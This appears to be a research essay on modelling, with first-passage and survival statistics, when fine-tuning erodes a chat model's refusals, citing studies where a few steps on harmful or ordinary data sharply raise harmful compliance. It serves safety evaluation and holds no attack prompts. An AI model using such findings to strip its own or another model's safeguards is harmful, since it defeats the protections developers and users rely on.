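# Predicting when fine-tuning breaks refusal: first-passage models of safety failure

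## Fine-tuning, refusal and first-passage times

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as how to rob a bank. Customers often train the finished model further on their own data, so that it answers in a house style or handles one kind of task well. This further training, called fine-tuning, can weaken the model's refusals even when the customer's data contain nothing harmful. Anyone who fine-tunes a model therefore has reason to ask how many training steps it will take before the model stops refusing, and whether that number would be the same if the training were repeated.

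One way to try to predict when fine-tuning will break refusal is to use a first-passage model, which treats training as a partly random process and computes when it first reaches a boundary. Here the boundary is a safety threshold on the refusal rate, the share of a fixed set of harmful test prompts that the language model declines to answer. The tester counts the language model as having failed if its refusal rate is below the threshold. A run's first-passage time is the first training step at which this happens.

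Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that let customers fine-tune their models or had announced plans to. If such a company could predict the training step at which refusal fails, it could stop the job before then, or at least know when to test the model. But if two runs with the same data and settings fail at very different steps, testing one doesn't reliably predict when the other will fail.

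### From refusal training to fine-tuning

After its first, long training, a language model can continue text but is much less likely to refuse requests than it will be after safety training. Developers then train it to reproduce refusals to harmful requests and use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which raises the probability of answers that people prefer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that this training mostly changes the first few tokens (word fragments) of an answer, and that a model without any safety training becomes much safer if its answer is forced to begin with a stock refusal phrase. A few steps of further training could plausibly remove a tendency that depends largely on an answer's opening words.

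Supervised fine-tuning, the usual kind, works from pairs of a prompt $u_i$ and a wanted answer $a_i$. Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Training lowers the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(a_i \mid u_i;\theta),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the wanted answer and $N$ is the number of examples. If the examples include no refusals, no part of this objective holds refusal in place.

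In one training step, the software takes a small batch of examples and computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest. It then moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction, with the learning rate setting how far. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose scaled product is added to it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, write the result as $W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. If $W$ is 4,096 × 4,096 and $r = 16$, the two thin matrices have about 131,000 entries in total, compared with 16.8 million in $W$.

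Papers give the length of a run in steps, epochs or examples. The number of samples seen is the number of steps times the batch size. This includes repeats, so five epochs over ten examples make 50 samples seen but only ten distinct ones. A first-passage time is measured in steps, but a headline figure such as "ten examples" gives only the number of distinct samples, not how long the training ran.

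### How quickly refusal fails

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two chat models for five epochs on ten harmful requests with harmful answers. The share of test prompts that drew a maximally harmful answer rose from 1.8% to 88.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a cost of less than 20 cents, and from 0.3% to 50.0% in Llama-2-7b-Chat. Ordinary instruction data did less damage. One epoch on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, raised that share from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. Dolly, a similar dataset, had a slightly smaller effect.

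Later work confirms the effect in newer models. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports harmful answers to as many as 85.7% of test prompts after full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of 138 fine-tuned models.

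| Run | Batch size | Steps | Samples seen | Distinct samples | Harmful answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi, Zeng and colleagues: Llama-2-7b-Chat, harmful data | 10 | 5 | 50 | 10 | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Qi, Panda and colleagues: Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful data | 64 | 6 | at most 384 | 100 | 1.5% → 87.9% |
| Guo and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Alpaca, full fine-tuning | 20 | 25 | 500 | 100 | 6.2% → 75.4% |
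| Cao and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Alpaca, LoRA, three runs | 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0.7% → 34.4–59.0% |

The table shows how little training is involved. Its percentages are not comparable across rows, because the test prompts and judges differ.

A first-passage model depends on the path of refusal during fine-tuning as much as on its end point. Qi, Panda and colleagues measured one run at unusually short intervals. The rate of harmful answers was 1.5% at the start, 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, so the run crossed a 50% threshold at step three or four. Fine-tuning on benign data weakens refusal more slowly. Cao and colleagues took intermediate measurements in some of their LoRA runs. Among those that ended with clearly weaker refusal, the median rise in harmful compliance was 9 points after 25 steps, 18 after 50, 20 after 100 and 22 after 200.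 That median curve would cross a ten-point threshold soon after step 25.

Some fine-tuning runs never break refusal. The same recipe left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refusing as before when the training data was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The training method also matters. Guo and colleagues found that the same Llama model gave harmful answers to 2.4% of prompts after LoRA fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and to 44.8% after LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000. LoRA therefore seems to delay the failure more than prevent it, at least at the settings they chose.

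### Why repeated runs differ

Researchers usually repeat a run by changing only the random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the examples. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, three seeds for the same model and dataset differed in final harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. When OLMo-2-13B was trained on a set of coding instructions, one seed ended more than ten points above the original model and the other two did not, so a ten-point threshold would count one run as failing within 200 steps and two as surviving. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained five seeds per setting in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. In their most extreme case, the share of harmful requests fulfilled after four epochs ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, though part of that gap is measurement error from randomly sampling the answers.

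These are differences in score at a fixed step, and differences in the failure step can be much larger or smaller. On the median curve above, compliance rises 9 points in the first 25 steps and 2 points in the last 100. A 5-point gap between two runs would therefore correspond to about 14 steps on the steep part of the curve and about 250 on the flat part. The predictability of the crossing depends heavily on where the threshold sits on the curve.

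The standard description of the randomness starts from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training rule. With learning rate $\eta$, step $t$ changes the weights by

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\hat g_t, \qquad \hat g_t = \nabla L(\theta_t) + \xi_t .$$

Here $\hat g_t$ is the gradient on the current batch, $\nabla L(\theta_t)$ is the gradient on the whole dataset, and $\xi_t$ is the difference between them, called gradient noise. The noise averages to zero over random batches, so each update is an average step, $-\eta\nabla L(\theta_t)$, plus a random error, $-\eta\xi_t$. If the examples in a batch of size $B$ are independent draws, the variance of the noise is proportional to $1/B$. The errors do not simply cancel over many updates, because each error changes the weights at which the next gradient is computed.

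Gradient noise is not always present. In the 2023 ten-example experiment on Llama-2, the batch size was also ten, so every batch was the entire dataset and $\xi_t$ was zero. The result could still depend on which ten examples the researchers picked, but not on random batch selection. The equation is also a simplification, because both Qi, Zeng and colleagues and Cao and colleagues trained with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent that rescales each weight's movement using past gradients.

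Some evidence suggests that the average step has a consistent component towards failure. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 Dolly examples and found that its weights drifted steadily in the direction that training on harmful data moves them. The model's safety score slipped from about 5 to 4 during the fastest part of the drift, then dropped below 1 after the drift had slowed, so safety did not fall in proportion to the drift.

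### A biased walk to a boundary

The mathematics of first passage is much older than language models. In *A First Look at First-Passage Processes*, Redner (2022) defines the first-passage probability as the probability that a random walk first reaches a given site at a specified time. One of his examples is an order to sell a share once its price reaches a set level.

A small example is enough to show the main features. A walker starts six paces from a boundary. At each step it moves one pace towards the boundary with probability 3/4 and one pace away with probability 1/4, so on average it gains half a pace per step. One possible path, written as the distance left, is 6, 5, 4, 5, 4, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0. This walker arrives at step 12, which is also the average for all walkers (six paces at half a pace per step). Individual arrivals scatter widely around it:

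| Step | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of walkers that have arrived | 18% | 38% | 55% | 68% | 84% | 92% | 96% |

All the walkers follow the same rule, but nearly a fifth arrive at the earliest possible step and 4% take more than twice the mean time. The mean is 12 steps and the standard deviation is 6, so the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 0.5. The distribution is skewed to the right, since the typical walker arrives by step 10 and a minority of slow walkers raise the mean.

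If the walkers keep moving after they reach the boundary, some wander back, so the fraction that have ever reached it can exceed the fraction currently at or beyond it. At step 12, these fractions are 68% and 65%. Redner calls the second kind of quantity an occupation probability. The two quantities also differ in fine-tuning whenever a refusal rate dips below the threshold and recovers.

The average arrival time in this example is finite because the walker is biased toward the boundary. Redner shows that an unbiased walker diffusing on a line with one boundary is still certain to arrive, but its average arrival time is infinite. With the same bias as before, moving the boundary to 24 paces away raises the average to 48 steps but the standard deviation to only 12, which halves the coefficient of variation to 0.25. A failure that builds up from many small, independent pushes should therefore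 come at nearly the same step in every run.

In fine-tuning, the distance to the boundary corresponds to a measure of how close the model is to failure, the bias to the average step, and the coin-flipping to gradient noise. Real steps vary in size and the bias changes during training, so the full theory uses stochastic differential equations and has more complicated formulas for the crossing time.

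### What a first-passage model has to predict

A first-passage model of refusal predicts the average fine-tuning step at which refusal fails, how much that step varies between repeated runs, and how both change with the learning rate or batch size. Any one of these predictions can be wrong even if the other two are correct.

Predicting the average first-passage time correctly would be useful, but it would provide little evidence for the random part of the model. When the drift is steady, the average is the distance to the threshold divided by the drift speed, so a straight line fitted to the first few checkpoints might predict it just as well.

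The spread is a harder test, because gradient noise has to account for it. Testing it takes many seeds and frequent checks in the same experiment, and the studies above have only one or the other. Cao and colleagues ran three seeds to the end but checked intermediate steps for only one. Fraser and colleagues ran five seeds but saved the model only once per epoch. With 14,624 examples and a batch size of 64, an epoch is about 229 steps, which is far too coarse an interval for timing failures that can happen within 50 steps.

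The simplest version of the model, which assumes plain SGD and a steady drift, predicts that doubling the learning rate should roughly halve the failure step. Doubling the batch size should leave the average failure step about the same, narrow the spread, and double the number of samples seen before failure.

The existing evidence on training settings only loosely supports this. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more harm, and suggested that larger and less stable updates were the reason. But over a single epoch, a batch size of 16 takes four times as many steps as a batch size of 64, so the extra steps, rather than noise, could explain the batch-size result. Fraser and colleagues warn that differences in the number of steps also confound comparisons between datasets of different sizes.

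The studies mostly agree on the learning rate. *DataRx* (2026) reports that higher rates generally gave better accuracy on the customer's task, which gives customers a reason to choose them, and that one weakly aligned model, Mistral, lost much of its safety even at a low rate. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that harmfulness rose with the learning rate and then levelled off. Its batch-size result is harder to explain. With 100 selected Dolly examples, harmfulness peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20. If the number of epochs was fixed, smaller batches meant more and noisier steps, which on the simple picture should have done at least as much damage.

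## Defining when refusal has failed

A first-passage time requires a boundary and a measurement that can cross it, and for refusal the tester has to choose both. Two testers can therefore date failure in the same fine-tuning run to different steps, or disagree about whether it failed at all, without either making a mistake. For simplicity, we assume every response to a harmful prompt is either a refusal or a harmful answer, so a threshold of 90% refusal is the same as a threshold of 10% compliance.

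### Choices behind a degradation curve

A degradation curve plots a safety score against training steps, and its starting level depends on the test prompts. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four chat models without further fine-tuning and collected 20 answers to each. The models fully complied with requests involving copyrighted text 45.9% of the time, while their answers to self-harm prompts got nearly the same label every time. A curve measured with many copyright requests therefore starts closer to failure than one measured without them.

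Somebody also has to decide which answers count as refusals. Researchers usually give this job to a judge, which is a second language model with written instructions. Larsen's two judges sorted the same 35,005 answers into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. They agreed on 89.1% of the labels, but the overall rates came out quite differently:

| What counts as compliance | Llama 3.1 70B as judge | Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge |
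|---|---|---|
| Full compliance only | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| Full or partial compliance | 13.0% | 19.6% |

With a 10% threshold, the models pass under the first rule and fail under the second, even before any fine-tuning. Other comparisons found much better or much worse agreement between judges. Cao and colleagues found that their two judges agreed on 98.7% of answers from LoRA fine-tunes, but on only 93.3% after full fine-tuning, which made the answers less fluent. So the judge may become less reliable as the model degrades. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.232 for a panel of seven judges, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

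The decoding temperature sets how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature zero, called greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token. Averaged over Larsen's four models, 7.8% of prompts changed label between repeated attempts at temperature zero and 19.4% did at temperature one. Greedy decoding gives a smoother curve, but users often run models at higher temperatures, so that curve may describe a setting few of them use.

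The threshold can be absolute, such as 10% compliance, or relative to the original model. Cao and colleagues used a rise of ten percentage points, which made sense because one of their models, Ministral-8B, already complied with 24.3% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. The size of the threshold also affects how many runs count as failures. Of their 120 LoRA fine-tunes, 74 exceeded a five-point threshold, 66 a ten-point threshold and 53 a fifteen-point threshold. One run of Qwen3-14B on the Dolly data missed the ten-point threshold by one answer out of 288.

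Finally, the tester chooses how often to check. Checking more often narrows the interval in which the crossing could have happened, but it takes more compute because each check means generating and judging hundreds of answers. It also gives measurement error more chances to produce a crossing that isn't real.

### First crossing, sustained crossing and occupancy

Write $R(t)$ for the measured refusal rate at step $t$, $c$ for the safety threshold, and $t_1 < t_2 < \dots$ for the steps at which the tester checks. The first crossing is

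$$T_1 = \min\{t_j : R(t_j) < c\}.$$

A sustained crossing requires the score to stay below the threshold for $k$ checks in a row:

$$T_k = \min\{t_j : R(t_j), R(t_{j+1}), \dots, R(t_{j+k-1}) < c\}.$$

The occupancy probability at step $t$ is $P(R(t) < c)$, the chance that a run is in the failure region at that step, whatever happened before. A tester can estimate it by repeating the run with many seeds and measuring the share that are failing at step $t$.

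Here is an invented run with a threshold of 90% and a check every ten steps:

| Step | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 98% | 97% | 94% | **89%** | 92% | 91% | **87%** | **84%** | **86%** | 91% | 93% |

The first crossing is at step 30. If failure requires three checks in a row below the threshold, the sustained crossing is at step 60, though the tester can't confirm it until step 80. If it requires four, there is no failure to record. At step 100 the run is back above the threshold, so that check would not add to the occupancy count, and someone who tested only the finished model would conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

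The right definition depends on the tester's goal. A company that will release only the final model cares mostly about occupancy at the last step. A company that wants to stop a job before refusal fails needs a crossing time. The first-passage formulas describe when the model's underlying refusal rate first crosses the threshold, but the tester sees only a noisy measurement of that rate. A sustained crossing in the measured curve can therefore estimate that time better than the first low reading.

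As with the random walkers, more runs may have crossed the threshold by a given step than are failing at that step. A theorem that puts a small upper bound on occupancy therefore does not limit how many runs crossed earlier and came back.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, report training trajectories in which harmful compliance rose early and then fell partly or most of the way back. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of training that adjusts what a model refuses, likewise found that harmful compliance could increase with further training, but not monotonically. Cao and colleagues classified their runs by the state at step 200, which is an occupancy measure, so a run that crossed at step 50 and recovered by step 200 would count as having kept its refusals.

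### False crossings

Suppose a model's true compliance rate stays at 7% throughout fine-tuning. The failure threshold is 10%, and the tester checks 50 times, each time with 440 fresh prompts drawn at random from a very large pool. The model never fails, but some checks will by chance contain more of the prompts it answers.

The number of harmful answers in one check, $X$, has a binomial distribution with 440 trials and probability 0.07. Its mean is 30.8 and its standard deviation is 5.4. The measured refusal rate falls below 90% if there are at least 45 harmful answers, and the exact probability of that is

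$$P(X \ge 45) = \sum_{k=45}^{440} \binom{440}{k}\, 0.07^k\, 0.93^{440-k} \approx 0.0074 .$$

That is less than one check in a hundred. But the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 independent checks is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0074)^{50} \approx 0.31 .$$

Nearly a third of perfectly stable runs would get a failure time. That share depends heavily on the exact failure threshold and the true compliance rate. It would be 44% if exactly 10% compliance (44 harmful answers) also counted as failure, and 94% under the original rule if the true rate were 8%.

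Requiring two failing checks in a row reduces the 31% to less than 0.3%, but it also makes detecting real failures slower and less certain. If compliance rose to 12%, a single check would detect it about 89% of the time, while a given pair of consecutive checks would both detect it about 79% of the time.

This calculation depends on the checks being independent, and in most experiments they aren't. Fifty checks with fresh prompts would take 22,000 prompts, far more than the usual test sets contain, so researchers reuse the same few hundred. If they also use deterministic decoding and the model's weights don't change, the model gives the same answers at all 50 checks, so they are no more informative than one. The chance of a false alarm is then 0.7% instead of 31%, but an unlucky set of prompts causes a false alarm at every check, so a sustained-crossing rule gives no protection.

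Fine-tuning changes the weights, so some answers will change between checks and others won't. The chance of a false alarm should therefore usually lie between 0.7% and 31%. A more precise estimate would require the correlation between the results of successive checks, which the binomial formula doesn't provide.

What counts as "false" depends on what the refusal rate is meant to measure. If it is defined as the share of one fixed set of prompts that the model declines, a deterministic measurement of it has no sampling error. Sampling error appears when the tester uses those 440 prompts to draw conclusions about harmful requests in general. In the example, this error has a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points and tends to shift the whole curve up or down. On Cao and colleagues' median curve, a shift of that size moves the crossing by about 3 steps on the steep part and about 60 on the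 flat part. The curves for all seeds tested on the same prompts are likely to shift in a similar direction, so comparisons between seeds are more trustworthy than the absolute failure step.

Random decoding on fixed prompts is different again. If the model answers prompt $i$ harmfully with probability $p_i$, and the average of these probabilities is $\bar p$, the variance of the number of harmful answers is

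$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i) = n\bar p(1-\bar p) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - \bar p)^2 ,$$

which is never larger than the binomial variance. Say that the model always answers 22 of the 440 prompts, answers another 44 of them one time in five, and always refuses the rest. Average compliance is still 7%, but the standard deviation falls from 5.4 answers to 2.7. The chance of a false alarm in 50 checks drops to about 1 in 10,000.

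Real measurements don't fit either case exactly. Larsen found that even at temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text in all five attempts for only 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%, probably because arithmetic on graphics processors isn't exactly repeatable. The Claude judge was also inconsistent, giving different labels to identical answers for 9 of the 154 prompts on which Qwen 2.5 had produced the same text five times.

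### How far repeated runs differ

Fraser and colleagues tested how far safety scores can be trusted after fine-tuning. They removed safety-related questions from Dolly and Alpaca, then trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on each dataset. They ran each of the four model-dataset combinations with five seeds for five epochs and saved a checkpoint after every epoch, producing 100 checkpoints. Another 50 came from a variant in which they trained Llama on its own answers.

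Fraser and colleagues tested these checkpoints on the 440 prompts of SORRY-Bench, ten in each of 44 categories ranging from terrorism to unqualified medical advice. The judge was a Mistral model that its makers had trained on human labels. It agreed with human annotators at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, a measure of agreement between two raters. They generated answers at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, and measured some models five times at 0.7 to separate measurement noise from differences between training runs.

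Fine-tuning on the original datasets raised harmfulness in all four combinations. Averaged over seeds, the score either rose or stayed at its higher level from one epoch to the next. Seeds differed most for Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs, where scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

Measurement noise could account for roughly half of that gap between 0.73 and 0.82. With 440 prompts and a true rate near 0.78, random decoding adds a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so the highest and lowest of five equally harmful models would differ by at most 4.6 points on average. The gap was also the most extreme result among many, so the typical difference between training runs is probably a good deal smaller than nine points.

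*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a narrower spread. After models were fine-tuned on several tasks in turn, 75.3% of harmful prompts succeeded on Mistral and 41.0% on Llama, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 2.5 points over three seeds. The other study's nine-point range over five seeds corresponds to a standard deviation of about four points, so the two spreads are closer than they first appear.

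The effect of these spreads on the failure time depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.78, only some of the five Llama runs would count as failed after four epochs. With a threshold of 0.5, all five would count as failed by then, but the checkpoints are a whole epoch apart, which is too coarse to measure how much the crossing times differed.

Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B on the Dolly and Alpaca questions with the original answers replaced by ones the model had generated itself. Safety fell much less than with the original answers. With the Dolly questions, it even improved after one epoch before ending slightly below its starting level. The number of training steps alone therefore doesn't determine the failure time. How much the data require the model to change seems to matter more, and a first-passage model would have to represent a smaller required change as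 a weaker drift toward failure.

The refusal label is also a poor measure of how bad an answer is. When asked for insults to use against a relative, the Llama and Mistral models trained on Dolly both gave answers that the judge counted as fulfilling the request. On a scale from 0 to 1, an automatic toxicity scorer gave Llama's answer 0.04 and Mistral's 0.90. A threshold based on toxicity could give a different failure time from one based on refusal.

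### Incomplete failure times

Even with a clear definition, a tester rarely observes the exact failure step. If a run passes at step 25 and fails at step 50, its first crossing came somewhere from step 26 to step 50. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) calls this interval censoring. If the run ends at step 200 without failing, the data are right-censored, and all the tester knows is that the failure time is greater than 200. (Strictly, an interval-censored crossing is the first one that the checks could detect, because a brief dip between two passing checks leaves no trace.)

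The survival curve summarizes such data. *X-CAL* (2021) defines it as one minus the cumulative distribution of the failure time $T$, so

$$S(t) = P(T > t)$$

is the share of runs that have not yet failed at step $t$. A survival curve of first crossings can only fall, whereas the share of runs currently passing can rise again when some of them recover.

Take ten invented runs of the same recipe, with checks at steps 25, 50, 100 and 200:

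| Steps | Runs that first fail | Share not yet failed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 3 | 70% |
| 26–50 | 2 | 50% |
| 51–100 | 1 | 40% |
| 101–200 | 0 | 40% |

The six failures, each dated to the check that detected it, average 46 steps. This average is misleading because it leaves out the four runs that lasted longest. The ordinary mean would require their failure times, which are unknown, and it may be infinite, as it is for Redner's unbiased walker.

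The restricted mean avoids the problem by counting only the steps up to a fixed horizon $h$:

$$E[\min(T, h)] = \int_0^h S(t)\,dt .$$

With $h = 200$, each surviving run contributes 200 steps. The restricted mean of the ten runs is 107.5 steps if every failure happened at the check that detected it, and 90.6 if every failure happened at the first possible step after the previous check. Interval censoring therefore leaves the mean uncertain by about 17 steps. A restricted mean can be interpreted only if its horizon is known, and two experiments are comparable only if they use the same horizon.

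Cao and colleagues' data have both kinds of censoring. They checked 40 LoRA runs at steps 25, 50, 100 and 200, and 18 of those runs had not failed at the end. If none of the 18 had failed and recovered earlier, the survival curve is at 45% at step 200. The curve does not isolate the effect of gradient noise, because each run used a different combination of model and dataset, and 15 of the 18 survivors had trained on school mathematics or medical exam questions. Measuring how much the failure time varies by chance would require a separate survival curve for each recipe, estimated from many seeds.

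Right censoring is fairly harmless when the researcher fixes the last step in advance. It can bias the results if the researcher stops runs because their refusal rate already looks weak, since those runs are the closest to failure. Researchers have applied survival methods to other failures of language models. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) fits right-censored models to failures during a conversation. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) studies how many answers it takes to sample an unsafe one, and warns that censoring can bias such estimates.

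### Average refusal and individual prompts

The refusal rate is an average over prompts, so it can look acceptable even when the model fails completely on some kinds of request. A model that answered all ten SORRY-Bench prompts in each of four categories and refused everything else would have a compliance rate of 40 out of 440, or 9.1%, which is below a 10% failure threshold. A model with 40 harmful answers scattered across all the categories would get the same score, although most people would probably consider the first failure more serious.

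Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove a general version of this point. For each safety prompt, they measure degradation as the fall in the log-probability of a desired safe answer, compared with the model before fine-tuning. Let $Z$ be the degradation of a randomly chosen prompt, counting only losses so that $Z$ is never negative. Suppose a developer requires the average of $Z$ to be at most $m$ and regards any degradation above $d$ as unacceptable, where $d > m$. Then for any fraction $q$ with $qd < m$, the average can meet the requirement while a fraction $q$ of the prompts degrade by more than $d$. They prove this by letting a fraction $q$ of the prompts degrade by slightly more than $d$ and leaving the others unchanged.

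With $m = 0.1$ and $d = 1$, for example, 5% of prompts could degrade by 1.5 each while the rest stay the same. The average would be 0.075, which is within the limit, but the safe answer would be about 4.5 times less probable on the degraded prompts. By Markov's inequality, the fraction of prompts that degrade by more than $d$ can't exceed $m/d$, which is 10% here. A strict enough limit on the average therefore does protect individual prompts, but it may be much stricter than the developer wants.

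Their experiments include a possible case of this. They gave Qwen-3.5-4B extra training on 5,000 safe answers and scored its responses to 700 harmful prompts with an automatic classifier. The share flagged as harmful fell from 43.0% to 35.0%, and the median harm score fell from 0.365 to 0.296. But the 90th percentile rose from 0.707 to 0.738 and the 99th from 0.938 to 0.961, so the worst responses seem to have become slightly worse while the typical response improved. The increases are small enough that the choice of prompts could explain them.

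Entesari and Fazlyab propose limiting the fraction of prompts whose degradation exceeds $d$, instead of the average degradation. That fraction could also be the score in a first-passage model, with failure defined as the first step where it exceeds, say, 5%.

A tester can also record a failure time for each prompt, meaning the first check at which the model answers it harmfully. This can reveal more failures than the refusal rate does. If a model answers 8% of prompts harmfully at one check and a completely different 8% at the next, the rate of harmful answers stays at 8%, although 16% of the prompts have failed at least once. But single prompts and small categories give very noisy data. A SORRY-Bench category has only ten prompts, so one changed answer moves its refusal rate by ten percentage points.

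## Reducing a model's weights to a measure of safety

Fine-tuning changes billions of weights at once, and no usable formula predicts when a random walk in billions of dimensions will cross a boundary. A first-passage model therefore needs a safety coordinate, a number computed from the weights or from the model's internal activity that tracks how close the model is to failure. It can also use a few such numbers together. For the random walkers, the coordinate was the number of paces left to the boundary.

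The refusal rate is a poor coordinate because it can stay near 98% while the weights move a long way. Early checks therefore contain little information about when it will fall. A useful coordinate would already be changing before the refusal rate falls.

### What a good coordinate has to do

Let $x_t$ denote the coordinate at step $t$. Models with the same value of $x$ should have about the same refusal rate, so that a link function $g$ can convert the coordinate into an expected refusal rate, $g(x_t)$. The safety threshold $c$ then corresponds to a fixed boundary $b$ on the coordinate, where $g(b) = c$.

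The future of $x$ should also depend on its present value and not on how the run got there. Mathematicians call this the Markov property, and the standard first-passage formulas assume it. It is a demanding condition. Suppose the coordinate is the distance the weights have moved along a fixed direction $v$ of length one, so that $x_t = \langle \theta_t - \theta_0, v\rangle$. Under SGD it changes by

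$$x_{t+1} - x_t = -\eta\,\langle \nabla L(\theta_t), v\rangle - \eta\,\langle \xi_t, v\rangle .$$

The first term on the right is the drift, and it depends on all the weights, not just on $x_t$. Two runs with the same $x$ can have different gradients and so approach the boundary at different speeds. The property holds approximately if the gradient along $v$ is similar for all the weights that training is likely to reach at a given $x$. AdamW's updates also use past gradients, so even the full set of weights isn't enough to determine the distribution of the next step.

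Finally, the link function and the boundary should transfer to new seeds and datasets. The drift can differ between datasets, since school mathematics may barely move $x$ while harmful examples move it quickly. But a given value of $x$ should indicate the same level of safety in every run. Otherwise a developer could predict failure on a new dataset only after observing the model fail on it.

### How steady movement produces a sudden fall

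A convenient link function is the logistic curve,

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(x - x_0)}},$$

where $x$ increases toward failure, $x_0$ is the value at which the model refuses half of the harmful prompts, and $k$ sets how steep the curve is. Take an invented run with $k = 2$ and $x_0 = 5$, in which the coordinate rises by 2 every 100 steps:

| Step | $x$ | $k(x - x_0)$ | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
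| 100 | 2 | −6 | 99.8% |
| 200 | 4 | −2 | 88.1% |
| 300 | 6 | 2 | 11.9% |

The coordinate moves equally far in both intervals, but refusal falls by 12 points in the first and 76 in the second. Someone who watched only the refusal rate might think the training had changed after step 200.

Solving $g(b) = c$ gives the boundary,

$$b = x_0 + \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{1-c}{c}.$$

A 90% threshold puts it at 3.90, which this run reaches at about step 195. A 50% threshold puts it at 5, which the run reaches at step 250.

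We can expect an S-shaped curve if the model stops refusing each prompt at that prompt's own value of $x$, because $g(x)$ is then the share of prompts whose tipping point has not yet been reached. When the tipping points are close together, $k$ is large and $g(x)$ falls abruptly. The link function therefore depends on the set of test prompts, and changing the prompts changes the boundary.

The link function has to be estimated from individual runs, not from their average. If half the runs have reached $x = 2$ and the other half $x = 6$, the average coordinate is 4 and the average refusal rate is 56%, but the curve gives a refusal rate of 88% at $x = 4$.

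A sudden fall in refusal could mean that the link function is steep or that the coordinate sped up. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) attributes sudden failures to smooth but accelerating damage along directions identified by Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the model's outputs are to each weight. Telling the two explanations apart requires measuring the coordinate and the safety score in the same run.

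### Projecting the weights onto a danger direction

Wang and colleagues made both measurements. They started from a chat model with weights $\theta_0$ and trained copies of it to be more harmful or safer. The differences in weights gave them two kinds of direction:

$$V_{\text{danger}} = \theta_{\text{harmful}} - \theta_0, \qquad V_{\text{safety}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_0 .$$

Each of the two danger directions came from supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 unsafe examples, taken from the Aegis dataset for one and from BeaverTails for the other. The safety direction came from direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

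They then fine-tuned the original model on ordinary data and computed the cumulative weight change $\Delta\theta_t = \theta_t - \theta_0$ and its projection onto each direction,

$$p(t) = \left\langle \Delta\theta_t, \frac{V}{\lVert V\rVert}\right\rangle .$$

The projection is the distance the weights have moved along $V$. In two dimensions, if $V$ points along (3, 4), a weight change of (3, 4) has a projection of 5. A change of (4, −3) is just as long but at right angles to $V$, so its projection is 0.

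The Qwen3-8B run on 5,000 Dolly examples lasted ten epochs at a batch size of 8, or 6,250 steps. Wang and colleagues used a low learning rate to make the path smoother. Their safety score was the average rating that a separate reward model gave to the answers, so unlike a refusal rate, it can be negative. The projection onto both danger directions rose from 0 to about 6 while the score fell from about 5 to 4. The score later dropped below 1, after the drift had slowed. The projection onto the safety direction stayed near zero throughout.

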